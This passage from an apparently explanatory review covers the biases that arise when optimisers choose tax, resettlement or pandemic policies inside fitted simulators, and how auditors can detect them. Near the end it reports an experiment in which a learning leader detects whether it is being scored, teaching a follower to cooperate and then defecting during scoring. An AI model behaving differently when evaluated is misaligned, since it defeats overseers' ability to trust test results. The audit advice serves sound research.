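The references are scored on their own training simulators, which favors them, so the estimated gap is on average the true gap plus the simulation optimization bias. In the tax example, with ten draws per set, the estimated gap would average 10 + 10 = 20 points, and the planner's report was too high by exactly that amount.

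Muratore and colleagues tested their controllers on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Controllers trained on a single simulator failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Those trained on varied simulators mostly worked. An existing method that also varied the simulator worked on the real machines too, so the experiment is stronger evidence for varying the simulator than for the stopping test.

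The estimate assumes that reality resembles one of the simulators the program can draw. If real people's ideal tax rate were 20 points below the simulated average, more draws would bring the estimated gap to zero while the planner settled on a rate 20 points too high. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that no method can estimate how well a policy transfers to a world from an unknown distribution. The estimate also depends on good reference policies, because the gap looks small if training gets stuck and the references are poor. Each round of the test requires training every reference as well as the candidate, which would take a lot of computation in a large simulated economy.

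### False gains in simulated refugee matching

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how often researchers evaluate a policy with the same model they used to choose it. The paper calls the resulting optimism the winner's curse. Model-based evaluation uses a model fitted to past data to predict what would have happened under the new policy, while model-free evaluation uses only outcomes that occurred.

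They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and presented the improvement as a main result. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, which the researchers read in full. Of the 55 papers that qualified, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of these scored the policy with the same model that had chosen it. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. The sample comes from one journal, but it includes 13 papers with structural models, such as those of queues and epidemics, which are closely related to policy simulators.

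To measure the possible damage, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of refugee resettlement. Resettlement agencies assign refugees to cities with limited places, and two research teams had proposed algorithms that predict where each refugee is most likely to find work. Those teams reported employment gains of 22% to 75%, based on their models. In the artificial world, a refugee's chance of finding work was

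½ · (personal effect) + ½ · (city effect)

Some people were more employable and some cities had more jobs, but no one benefited more than anyone else from being in a particular city. Every city was full, so moving one person to a better city meant moving someone else out. All assignments therefore had the same expected employment rate, and the true gain from matching was zero.

The researchers matched the traits of the refugees and the sizes of 43 locations to published US data. They trained prediction models on 33,000 artificial refugees, used them to assign 1,000 others, and repeated the assignment 250 times. With boosted decision trees, which one of the original teams had used, the predicted gain was around 60%. A penalized regression and a type of random forest produced smaller false gains, but Bastani and colleagues warn that both did worse than the trees in other versions of the simulation.

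One of the original teams had also checked its results by refitting the model to resampled data. In the artificial world, this check reduced the false gain from the trees but left it large. It slightly increased the false gain from the regression, because the refitted models had the same error. It removed most of the false gain from the random forest, but not in every version of the simulation.

The experiment shows that this evaluation can show a large gain when none exists. It doesn't show that the real algorithms fail, and model-free estimates from one algorithm's developers have since supported its gains. Scoring a planner in its own simulator is like the evaluations in the 35 papers that reused their model, so a high score is weak evidence of a real gain, even if it barely changes between runs.

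### Four justifications that do not remove the bias

Researchers usually defend model-based evaluation by pointing out that the model predicts new data accurately, that past treatments were random, that the model is flexible enough to contain the truth, or that they used separate data to choose and to evaluate the policy. Bastani and colleagues prove that even all four together are not enough.

One of their counterexamples is easy to recast as a tax. Revenue rises in a straight line from 0 at a rate of 0% to 100 at a rate of 99%, then drops in a straight line to 0 at a rate of 100%. An analyst has unlimited, noise-free data from places that set their rates at random, and fits a straight line through the origin:

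predicted revenue = 99.5 × tax rate

This line explains 96% of the variation in revenue. It predicts the highest revenue, 99.5, at a rate of 100%, where the actual revenue is 0. This happens even though the model is accurate on average and the past rates were random. Splitting the data doesn't help, because each half produces the same line. The error affects only 1% of past cases, so it hardly changes the average accuracy, but the optimizer chooses a policy that puts everyone where the model is wrong.

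Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unrealistic. They needed it because their example has only one variable. When a policy depends on many personal traits, there are far more combinations of traits for which a model can be wrong without much effect on its average accuracy. A later check is meant to find such combinations by testing whether the policy leaves the range of the data.

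The line fails because it is the wrong shape, but the second example doesn't have that problem. Refugees go to city A or city B, and a trait x raises earnings by b·x in both. Almost all past refugees went to B, so the data contain little evidence about whether x would help as much in A. The analyst uses ridge regression, which keeps estimates stable by penalizing large coefficients. The regression splits the effect into two equal parts, one that applies in both cities and one that applies only in B.

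The fitted model therefore predicts that people with high x do better in B and people with low x do better in A. Assigning people this way appears to raise average earnings by about 0.2b but has no effect. The model is accurate for the people in the data and could represent the true relationship. A second model trained on separate data would split the effect in the same way and predict the same false gain. Unlike in the tax example, more data would eventually solve the problem here, because a larger sample needs a weaker penalty.

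The general reason is that model-based evaluation has an average error of

E[ Σ_t π(t | x) · R(x, t) ]

where π(t | x) is the probability that the new policy gives treatment t to a person with traits x, and R(x, t) is the model's average error for that combination. Accuracy tests weight the errors by what the old policy did. This formula weights them by what the new policy does, and the planner chose that policy partly because the errors there were favourable. Sample splitting removes the part of R that comes from chance but not the part that every sample reproduces.

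### When cross-fitting makes the bias worse

A doubly robust estimate uses real outcomes to correct the model's predictions. It starts with the outcome the model predicts for each person under the new policy. If the person's past treatment matches the one the new policy would choose, it adds the prediction error (the actual outcome minus the predicted one) divided by the probability of that treatment. If these probabilities are known and the policy was chosen on other data, the estimate is unbiased even when the outcome model is poor.

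Analysts often add cross-fitting, predicting each person's outcome with a model trained on other people. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested whether this also removes the optimizer's curse when the same data are used to choose and evaluate the policy. The policies treated the fraction of people with the highest predicted benefit. In all eight settings where Li knew the true effects, cross-fitting only the outcome model increased the bias, by 16% to 36%.

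Suppose a person would earn 10 on average after treatment but happened to earn 14, and the policy selects people like them partly because of this lucky result. A model trained on this person might predict 13, leaving a gap of 1. With a treatment probability of one half, the correction doubles the gap, so the estimate is 15. A cross-fitted model predicts 10, so the gap is 4 and the estimate is 18. This prediction is more accurate, but the estimate is further from 10 because the luck is in the outcome itself and the correction now counts all of it.

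Splitting the data before choosing the policy was the remedy that worked. Li learned a policy on one part of the data, evaluated it on another and then rotated the parts, which reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. However, this procedure estimates the average value of policies learned in this way, not the value of the one policy learned from all the data. The difference was small in the two settings where Li measured it. Seven of the eight settings used the same set of people with different artificial outcomes, so the percentages may not hold for other populations.

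### Corrections that remain valid

The easiest correction for a simulated policy is to freeze the winner and score it again, along with the status quo policy, on random seeds that weren't used in the search. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that a second score is unbiased for the winner if it is independent of the first and unbiased for every candidate. Scores on fresh seeds meet this condition as estimates of a policy's average score in the simulator. They remove the bias from selecting a policy that scored well by chance, but they don't correct errors in the agents, code or welfare measure.

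Several statistical methods correct the winner's score without setting data aside. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) use a formula to calculate the expected optimism, then remove it from the score. In an investment problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, their corrected estimate followed the true cost closely enough to find the best setting. The uncorrected estimate was too low, and the estimate from five-fold cross-validation, which learns each decision from only 80% of the data, was too high. Their main method requires independent observations from the real distribution. If a simulator generates the observations, the method corrects the score towards the simulator's average, much as fresh seeds do.

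Bastani and colleagues conclude that such corrections are sound when each option's score is unbiased to begin with. The scores are unbiased in a randomized experiment that compares a limited number of treatments and gives everyone in a group the same one, because each group's average outcome can be calculated without a model. That condition generally fails once a fitted model decides who gets which treatment.

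For targeted programmes, the valid choice is inverse probability weighting on data that played no part in choosing the policy. The analyst keeps only the N people's outcomes where the past treatment happened to match the new policy, and weights each by the probability p_i of that treatment:

estimated value = (1/N) · Σ_matching Y_i / p_i

This works if the old policy assigned treatments at random with known probabilities and had some chance of assigning every treatment the new policy uses. But the estimates can be noisy. With 43 equally likely cities, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match a proposed assignment, and in the refugee simulation the estimates were unbiased but too scattered to be useful. A doubly robust estimate can reduce the noise. It is also safer when analysts have to estimate the probabilities. In Li's tests, estimating them increased the share of cases in which weighting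 was off by more than 10% from 6% to between 37% and 63%, but hardly affected the doubly robust estimates.

A subsidy that an agency once allocated by lottery could meet these conditions, but a national income tax cannot, because everyone faces the same schedule and it was not assigned at random. The analyst can still rescore the tax on new random seeds and shrink its estimated gain, though the σ in the shrinkage formula must then include a judgement about how wrong the simulated taxpayers may be.

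## Checking whether the policy leaves the range the simulator was fitted to

A simulator's calibrated range is the set of policies and conditions for which its builders fitted it to data or checked it against data. The simulator also scores policies outside that range, but those scores depend on the form of its equations, which is untested there. Nothing keeps a planner inside the range, so someone has to check whether the winning policy falls outside it.

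### How a policy creates situations without data

Accuracy tests weight a model's errors by what the old policy did, which already allowed false gains in the refugee example. There, the new policy changed only who went to which city. A tax or a lockdown also changes the situations people face later, so errors that hardly mattered in the past can become important. Suppose a simulator is off by 1% in the situations that made up 95% of the past, and by 40% in the rest. Its average error is about 3% on past data, but about 24% under a policy that puts people in the rare situations 60% of the time. Researchers call this change in how often each situation occurs policy-induced distribution shift.

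A policy has most obviously left the fitted range when it uses a setting that nobody has tried, such as an 85% tax in a country where rates have ranged from 20% to 40%.

A policy can also combine familiar settings in new ways. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* estimates that night curfews in Europe reduced transmission by 13%, but notes that a curfew may do less where all gatherings are already banned. A simulator that always applies the 13% reduction could overestimate the combined effect of the two measures. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) presents a tool for models of where species live that detects both values outside the usual range and new combinations of values. It notes that a combination can be new even when each variable is well within its usual range.

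Finally, the policy may lead to states that are not in the data. Suppose a planner keeps infections low all winter with rules that governments have used before. By spring, the population has little immunity and has lived under restrictions for months, and people may no longer obey the rules as they did at first. Checking only the policy's settings would miss this, so the analyst should also compare the infections, unemployment and time under restrictions in the simulated run with the historical record. Even this comparison can miss a new situation if the simulator wrongly predicts that it won't arise.

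### A tax chosen from a straight line

A small example shows how much damage an accurate simulator can do outside its range. Suppose that taxable income, as a share of what people would report with no tax, is √(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. Revenue is then t√(1 − t). The current rate is 30%, and past rates have ranged from 20% to 40%. The modeller doesn't know the true formula and uses the straight line that touches the curve at t = 0.30:

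simulated income = (1.7 − t) / (2√0.7) ≈ 1.016 − 0.598t

Between 20% and 40%, this line is within 0.3% of the true values, so it would pass almost any test on past data. The planner chooses the tax rate t that maximizes revenue, which is t times simulated income. Since t(1.7 − t) peaks at t = 0.85, it picks a tax rate of 85%.

| Tax rate | Simulated revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (status quo) | 0.251 | 0.251 |
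| 40% | 0.311 | 0.310 |
| 66.7% (true best) | 0.412 | 0.385 |
| 85% (planner's choice) | 0.432 | 0.329 |

The planner's predicted gain over the status quo is 0.181, but the actual gain is 0.078, or 43% of the prediction. A 44% tax would have raised as much revenue as the 85% tax, so even a cap on how far the rate could move would have cost the government little or nothing.

The error arises because true income falls faster and faster as the rate rises, while the line falls at a constant pace. At 85%, the line overstates income by 31%. More data from between 20% and 40% would hardly help unless they were precise enough to show the slight bend in the income curve.

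### Measuring the distance from the data

The first check is to plot the chosen policy alongside every past one. In the tax example, the chosen rate is 45 points above the highest past rate, more than twice the width of the historical range. The plot should also show how often the policy changes. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) lets its planner act once every ten days over 300 days, which allows at most 30 changes, compared with the 20 the authorities had made.

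Plots become hard to read when a policy has many settings. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, recommend a version of Gower's distance, which compares two points x and y on K variables:

G² = (1/K) · Σ_k |x_k − y_k| / r_k

Here r_k is the range of variable k in the data. A G² of 0.3 means that two points differ by 30% of the data's range, averaged over the variables. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count a past observation as near the proposal if the two are closer than roughly the average distance between past observations. If past tax rates were spread evenly from 20% to 40%, that average would be about 0.33. The 85% tax is 2.25 from the closest past rate, so no observation is near it.

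Their second test uses the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of past observations. For one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest, and for two, it is the polygon that a rubber band would form around the data points. The hull can be used to detect unseen combinations. For example, if strict lockdowns always came with generous subsidies and mild ones with small subsidies, the data lie along a diagonal, and a strict lockdown with small subsidies falls outside the hull.

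Political scientists often ask what would happen if a democracy became an autocracy or the reverse, and King and Zeng applied the hull to this question. Of 5,814 cases, each covering one country in one year, only 28.4% stayed inside the hull after the switch. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside because the data included similar autocracies, while Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside.

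Testing whether a policy lies inside the convex hull of the data has two weaknesses. If the data has a gap in the middle, a policy can be inside the hull but far from any data point. And *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 variables, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. The test would then flag nearly every policy, including harmless ones. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses an enlarged hull for this reason. For a policy simulator, testing only the few variables that most affect the result is often simpler.

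Another measure, the dissimilarity index, comes from environmental mapping. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, scale and weight the variables, then divide a new point's distance to the nearest data point by the average distance between data points. In their illustration, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, which gives an index of 1.07. The software package *waywiser* (2023) describes their cut-off as the 75th percentile of the index in the training data plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. Prediction errors often grow as the index rises.

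But an isolated observation can make a whole region look covered. If one state once closed its schools for a year, a year-long closure would have a close neighbour in the data, even though that state may have been unusual. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts the data points within the cut-off distance.

There is good evidence that learned simulators fail where data are scarce. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a neural network to predict video of 200 simulated control tasks. They tested three warning signs, one of which was how much repeated predictions differed when only the random seed changed. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each sign's correlation with prediction quality was about 0.80 in absolute value. Such signals depend on the model becoming erratic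 when it lacks data, so they would miss errors in a fixed equation like the tax line, which gives the same answer on every seed.

### Comparing simulators that fit the past equally well

Distance from the data doesn't reveal how large the error is. King and Zeng prove a limit on how far two models can disagree. If the models agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, then at distance D from the centre their predictions differ by at most

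(L₁ + L₂) · D

The predictions of models that fit the past can differ more as the policy moves further outside the range the simulator was fitted to, but the actual difference may be smaller than the largest possible one. To measure it, the analyst has to build other models that fit the past and run them on the chosen policy.

The table does this for the tax example. It adds a quadratic curve and an exponential curve that match true income and its slope at a 30% tax rate. All three models are within 0.6% of true income for tax rates between 20% and 40%.

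| Model of income | Revenue at 40% | Revenue at 85% | Rate the planner picks | Promised revenue | True revenue at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.311 | 0.432 | 85% | 0.432 | 0.329 |
| Quadratic | 0.310 | 0.377 | 71% | 0.395 | 0.382 |
| Exponential | 0.312 | 0.480 | 100% | 0.507 | 0 |
| Truth | 0.310 | 0.329 | 67% | 0.385 | 0.385 |

The three models predict nearly the same revenue at a 40% tax, but at 85% their predictions range from 0.377 to 0.480. An analyst can tell from this spread that the data do not determine how much an 85% tax would raise. The true figure, 0.329, is below all three predictions, so the spread is not a margin of error.

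With the exponential model, the planner picks a tax of 100%, which would raise no revenue in reality. An optimum on the boundary of the permitted range is suspect because the score was still rising at the limit. The simulator may lack whatever makes extreme settings work badly in reality. But some boundary optima are correct, such as a subsidy of zero for a useless product.

Agreement between models can be misleading if they share a functional form, the general shape of their equations. Suppose the analyst checks the straight line by making it 5% steeper or 5% flatter, while keeping it correct at 30%. Both lines still fit past incomes to within 0.7%. The planner picks rates of 82% and 89% and predicts revenue of 0.419 and 0.447. The predictions are similar, but both exceed 0.385, the most that any tax rate can raise. Both are too high because the models are all straight lines and can't represent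 the bend in the true relationship. King and Zeng observe that researchers who test their models in this way often change the control variables and keep the functional form.

Models with the same form can also make very different predictions, even when that form is correct. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a standard epidemic model. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others early on, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Two versions with identical fits to the early cases predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

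For example, cases grow by about 10% a day if β is 0.3 and people are infectious for 5 days, but also if β is 0.15 and they are infectious for 20 days. At the peak, about 6% of the population is infected in the first version and 30% in the second. If a lockdown halves β, cases fall by 5% a day in the first version but still grow by 2.5% a day in the second. A planner with only the first version could therefore choose a lockdown that fails. Medical studies of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two versions, but more early case counts would not.

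### The AI Economist's COVID-19 simulator

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applies the AI Economist's method to the pandemic in the United States. The simulated agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each of which sets the strictness of its restrictions on a ten-level scale. The planner is the federal government, which chooses how much to pay residents, up to about $55 per person per day. Each government's welfare score combines deaths and economic output.

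The researchers fitted the simulator to data through November 2020 on each state's restrictions, deaths and unemployment, and on federal payments. They used December to tune it. They modelled each state's transmission rate as a linear function of its strictness 29 days earlier, the delay with the strongest correlation. When they ran the simulator with the real policies, it explained 80% of the variance in unemployment and 39% of the variance in deaths in 2020. For the first four months of 2021, which they had not used in the fitting, it explained 54% and 35%.

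The learned policies were stricter than the real ones at the start and eased faster. In the simulator, they raised federal welfare by 4.7% and reduced deaths, but increased average unemployment. Federal payments were about $35 billion, compared with the actual $630 billion. When the researchers quadrupled the federal government's relative weight on health, payments rose to $4.4 trillion, seven times the actual amount.

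The data contain only one payment total, and both of these totals are far from it. The data also cannot show how states would respond to them, because the researchers assumed that payments make states more willing to accept strict rules. Strict rules with almost no payments are a new combination. In the simulator, strictness reduces transmission by the same amount however much people are paid, but in reality people who cannot afford to stay home may go to work.

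The $35 billion is also close to the lower boundary of zero because of how federal welfare is scored. A dollar of payments adds a dollar to the states' output, but the federal score subtracts a borrowing cost of at least a dollar. The score does not count the benefit of protecting households from hardship, so payments can improve it only by leading states to adopt stricter rules.

The third departure concerns the state of the population. In the simulator, a given level of strictness produces the same transmission rate however long people have lived with restrictions. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that public adherence may decline with fatigue and that their model extrapolates to situations nobody has seen.

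Even within the historical range, estimates of what restrictions do may be wrong. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review, notes that governments imposed rules in response to case counts and combined them in many ways. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* found that Americans changed their behaviour voluntarily around the time rules were imposed. Methods without a control group tended to attribute the effect of this caution to the rules, and so overestimated what the rules did. The line fitted in the AI Economist simulator relates each state's transmission to its own strictness, without a control group, so it could overestimate the effect of strict rules in the same way.

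The researchers tested the policies' robustness by multiplying the effect of strictness on transmission by 0.85 to 1.15 and its effect on unemployment by 0.5 to 1.5. The learned policies beat the real ones across most of this grid and lost only when both effects changed strongly. This is useful evidence about errors in the size of the effects, but every simulator in the grid has the same straight-line relationship and leaves out fatigue and infections that cross state borders. A harder test would let the effect of restrictions fade over time or level off at high strictness. Trott and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies.

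### What a fit to past cases can certify

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) compared their pandemic simulator with recorded cases in six countries. They measured the gap between total simulated and total recorded new cases as a fraction of the recorded total.

| Country | Relative error in total cases |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.29 |
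| Argentina | 0.31 |
| Italy | 0.38 |
| Vietnam | 0.49 |
| New Zealand | 0.79 |
| United States | 0.91 |

Two older types of simulator had errors between 155 and 5,502 on the same measure, so the comparison is enough to reject Chen and Zilka's implementations of them. But an error of 0.91 means the simulated US total was wrong by 91%. The measure also ignores timing, so a simulator could get the total right and put the wave in the wrong month. The AI Economist team's test on 2021 data is more informative for policy because it checked forecasts for a later period in which states were changing their restrictions.

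Chen and Zilka calibrated the transmission rate to periods when countries had no restrictions. In a separate formula, a closure of strength a reduces daily contacts from 10 to 10/(1 + 0.2a). With the simulator's transmission rate of 0.02 and recovery rate of 0.14, a new outbreak begins to shrink once a is slightly above 2. The calibration data cover only uncontrolled spread, so they cannot be used to check that threshold. In a sensitivity test, closures of strength 3 raised the average error from 0.39 to almost 1, which suggests that the simulated outbreak nearly vanished. Closures are therefore powerful in the simulator, but they may not be as powerful in a real country.

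The planner can set closures anywhere from 0 to 10, while real closures stayed below 3. When the objective balanced health against the economy, the planner's closures also stayed below 3, so these settings pass the range check. For denser populations, it used measures up to three times as strong. When the objective put the economy first, the planner set no restrictions, the lower limit of its range, because the cost formula counts closures and quarantine but not the economic harm of illness and death.

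Chen and Zilka recommend their simulator for comparing the consequences of policies, not for predicting exact case numbers. But a comparison of closures depends on the closure formula, and fitting the simulator to uncontrolled spread does not test that formula.

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) relied on even less evidence in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. They adjusted the spread rate of their simulated virus until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as in Sweden, which they chose because it had imposed the fewest restrictions. They searched between 0.01 and 0.03 and chose 0.03, so a value above the range might have fitted better. A planner then used the simulator to choose among five stages of restriction, although Sweden's data provide little evidence about the strictest ones. Kompella and colleagues explain that they mainly wanted to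 show that calibration was possible, and they note that real decisions would require local data.

A good fit to past case totals can show that a simulator reproduces those totals under the policies that were in force. To test its response to stricter rules, modellers could fit it without data from the states with the strictest rules, then use it to predict what happened there. Accurate predictions would support using the simulator for rules about that strict, provided the states were otherwise similar and voluntary caution doesn't explain the result.

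## Auditing how the simulation handles learning, time and scoring

Even when a policy stays inside the calibrated range, its gain can come from the way the program runs. Most tests for this need only the code and some computing time, so an auditor can run them before asking whether the simulated people are realistic. Experiments have shown that planners can benefit from agents that are still learning, that a learning firm can gain market power it should not have, and that programs may score the same outcome inconsistently. The end-of-run borrowing and perverse welfare weights described below are inferences from how simulators work, not reported exploits.

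### Agents that are still learning

When planner and agents train side by side, the planner may score a new tax by behaviour left over from an earlier one.

Suppose that fully adapted taxpayers each report an income of 100(1 − t) at tax rate t. At the current rate of 20%, each reports 80 and pays 16. The best rate is 50%, which raises 25 from each. If the planner scores every new rate when taxpayers have moved only halfway from 80 to their new income, it calculates revenue as t(90 − 50t) and picks a rate of 90%, with a score of 40.5. Once the taxpayers finish adapting, they each report an income of 10 and pay 9, less than they pay now. If they had moved four-fifths of the way before scoring, the planner would have picked 60%, with a score of 28.8, and the tax would have gone on to raise 24, close to the maximum of 25. Scoring too early therefore inflates the score, and it can also lead the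 planner to a much worse rate if taxpayers still have far to adapt.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, give two conditions that prevent this:

1. For each policy the planner tries, the program computes the agents' best response.
2. The program scores the policy against that best response.

If both conditions hold, the highest-scoring policy and the agents' response form a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to the policy that serves it best, knowing that everyone else will respond as well as they can. Gerstgrasser and Parkes find that the AI Economist breaks the first condition because it does not train its agents to convergence for each tax. Its agents learn faster than its planner, with forty updates to the planner's four in each round of training and three times the learning rate, but this only brings them closer to convergence.

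The method in *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) fails the second condition because it adds up the planner's reward while the agents are still learning. Neither method is therefore guaranteed to reach the intended equilibrium, though either may still do so. Gerstgrasser and Parkes report that the method of Balaguer and colleagues reached or came very close to the theoretical optimum in all 12 small games they used for comparison.

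Balaguer and colleagues count the learning period because real institutions also deal with people who are still adjusting. They tested their method on 236 groups of four people, who decided over ten rounds how much to pay into a shared fund. The learned rule for dividing the fund did about as well as in simulation and beat the standard rules, although the researchers discarded 39% of the responses because participants dropped out. Counting the learning period makes sense if simulated agents adjust about as fast as people do. In a tax simulator, however, that speed usually depends on the learning rate a programmer chose, which nobody has compared with how fast real taxpayers adjust.

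Counting rewards from rounds when agents are still learning can also lead the planner to choose a worse policy. Suppose policy X is worth 1 per round after agents spend 5 rounds learning to respond, and policy Y is worth 2 per round but takes 60 rounds to learn. Over 100 rounds X scores 95 and Y scores 80, so the planner picks X, although Y is twice as good from then on. Gerstgrasser and Parkes produced this failure in a game with two choices. When the leader received rewards while the follower was learning, it no longer reliably found the best policy, and it consistently settled on the wrong one if failing to coordinate carried a penalty.

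*LLM Economist* measured how much adjustment time matters in a tax simulation. Its planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare with tax years of 8 steps, 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128, and 256 steps brought no further gain. The plateau occurs because the workers' utility stopped changing about 120 steps after a new tax. A shortage of attempts does not explain the poor results with short tax years, since every run had between about 23 and 47 tax years and the run with the longest years had the fewest.

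### Planners that steer the learning

Longer training does not help if a planner can keep exploiting the way agents learn. Many learning programs favour whichever action has earned the most so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that in some games an opponent can earn more from such a learner, round after round, than by committing to any one strategy against a player who always gives the best response. The opponent can predict the learner's next move from its past earnings, so it can build up a good record for one action and then exploit the learner's preference for that action.

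A planner that resets taxes every year might do the same by taxing investment lightly until the agents have learned to invest, then taxing it heavily. Real governments are also tempted to do this, but real investors can read the news and anticipate the change. Deng and colleagues also prove that the advantage disappears if the learner has only two actions, or if it meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. A learner meets this standard if, for each action it chose, no other single action would have served it noticeably better in the rounds where it made that choice.

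A planner can also behave differently while the agents are learning about it. Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave a leader a signal that showed whether the follower was learning or the game was being scored. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the leader rewarded cooperation during the learning rounds, which taught the follower to cooperate, and then defected throughout the scored game. An auditor should therefore check the planner's inputs for step counters or flags that reveal when scoring begins.

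### Retraining the agents under a frozen policy

The test for these faults is to stop the planner and let the agents catch up:

1. Freeze the policy, including any rule by which it changes over time.
2. Retrain the agents from scratch under it, with several random seeds.
3. When training has levelled off, hold all agents but one fixed, retrain that one alone and record how much its utility rises. Repeat this for agents of each type.
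4. If none gains appreciably, rescore the policy. Do the same for the status quo policy, with agents retrained under that.

If the reported gain came from slow learners, it shrinks or disappears under this test. In the tax example, revenue from the 90% rate would fall from 40.5 to 9. Gerstgrasser and Parkes ran a shorter version of the test after each experiment, training the follower for 50 more iterations against the frozen leader. The follower improved only in experiments they had designed to fail.

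Retraining the agents from scratch matters because what they learned under earlier policies can keep them from finding a better response. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes let a follower keep what it had learned between changes of policy, leader and follower could get stuck in an outcome that was worse for the leader. But untrained agents that face the full penalty for working and full taxes at once may learn to do nothing, so the retraining should phase both in, as the AI Economist's training did. If different random seeds lead to different stable behaviours, the auditor should report the whole range of scores.

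The procedure is practical because it is applied to one or two finished policies instead of every candidate. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, 2022) used best-response checks in an economy with 100 workers, 10 firms and a planner. Methods that build convergence into training still need the final test. Rawat explains that the method behind the fourfold gain in the TaxAI simulator alternates between training the population until it nearly reaches its best response and optimizing the government against a fixed population. In the second stage, the government can move away from the policy to which the population has adapted.

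Real people may never reach a best response, so *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests its leader against followers whose reactions are 5% to 35% too weak. An auditor of a simulated tax policy could add similar runs to check whether the policy's gain depends on taxpayers optimizing perfectly.

### Firms with false market power

Fully trained agents can still settle on the wrong behaviour if the program gives them power that their real counterparts lack. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, show this in a standard model of the labour market. Firms post vacancies, and the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers is called market tightness, θ. In a tight market, vacancies are harder to fill and workers can bargain for higher wages. The wage is

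w = (a share of the worker's marginal output) + (1 − η)b + ηcθ

where b is the unemployment benefit, c is the cost of a vacancy and η is the workers' bargaining power.

The economic model has so many firms that none can affect tightness (θ) by itself. With parameters chosen to match Japan, its equilibrium θ is 0.78. Chen and Zhang then trained a single reinforcement learning agent as the firm, and the program calculated θ from that agent's vacancies. The agent learned to post few vacancies, so θ settled at around 0.1, which reduced the wage of everyone it employed.

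The firm was optimizing well, but it had become a monopsonist, the only buyer of labour. With a tightness of 0.1, the paper's formulas give a wage of about 0.70 and a profit of about 0.3 per quarter, compared with 0.83 and 0.168 in the competitive equilibrium. An unusually high profit is therefore a useful sign of this problem.

This experiment had no planner, but a planner using the faulty simulator could recommend a minimum wage to fix a problem that the code had created. A minimum wage can raise employment when one employer holds wages down, but it tends to reduce employment in a competitive market. Some real employers do have market power, such as the only hospital in a remote town, so the aim is to give simulated firms as much market power as their real counterparts have.

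Chen and Zhang's repair, called a mean-field method, separates the firm's choice from the market:

1. Guess a value of θ.
2. Train the firm while θ stays fixed, so that its own vacancies cannot change the wage through θ.
3. Calculate the θ that would result if every firm behaved this way.
4. Repeat with the new value until θ stops changing.

They also corrected what they describe as a discounting error. In the economic model, the marginal profit from a worker must cover (r + λ)c/q, where r is the interest rate, λ is the share of jobs that end each quarter, c is the vacancy cost and q is the chance of filling a vacancy. They argue that the learning firm counts only λc/q, ignoring the interest it could have earned on the money. With r at 0.01 and λ at 0.0144, the true cost is 1 + r/λ, or about 1.7, times what the firm counts, so they multiplied the vacancy cost by this factor.

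With both corrections, tightness settled near 0.78. Chen and Zhang also tested each correction alone (an ablation). With only the mean-field repair, the firm hired too much and tightness was too high. With only the higher vacancy cost, the firm still held wages down and tightness stayed far too low.

However, Chen and Zhang's explanation of the second error is doubtful. They derive it by maximizing steady-state profit, but their learning firm is supposed to maximize discounted profit. Its discount factor is 0.99, which is almost exactly 1/(1 + r), the factor in the economic model. With that factor, solving the paper's equation for the firm's value gives the cost (r + λ)c/q without any adjustment. The excess hiring may therefore come from the training algorithm or its settings. Before changing a cost to fix such a gap, an auditor should solve a small version of the firm's problem exactly and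 compare the solution with what the agent learned.

An auditor can test for false market power by copying the whole population, along with its land and resources, ten or a hundred times and checking whether prices, profits and the policy's gain per person change. This test would be worthwhile for the AI Economist, which has only four or ten agents and whose planner beat the Saez tax by less with ten agents than with four. Part of the planner's advantage comes from accounting for how a tax on the top builder lowers the price of wood and stone. That effect should persist in a large economy, because every skilled builder would face the same tax. But with four agents, the top builder might also hold back purchases to push prices down, which no single buyer could do in a large market.

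### Debts that fall due after the run ends

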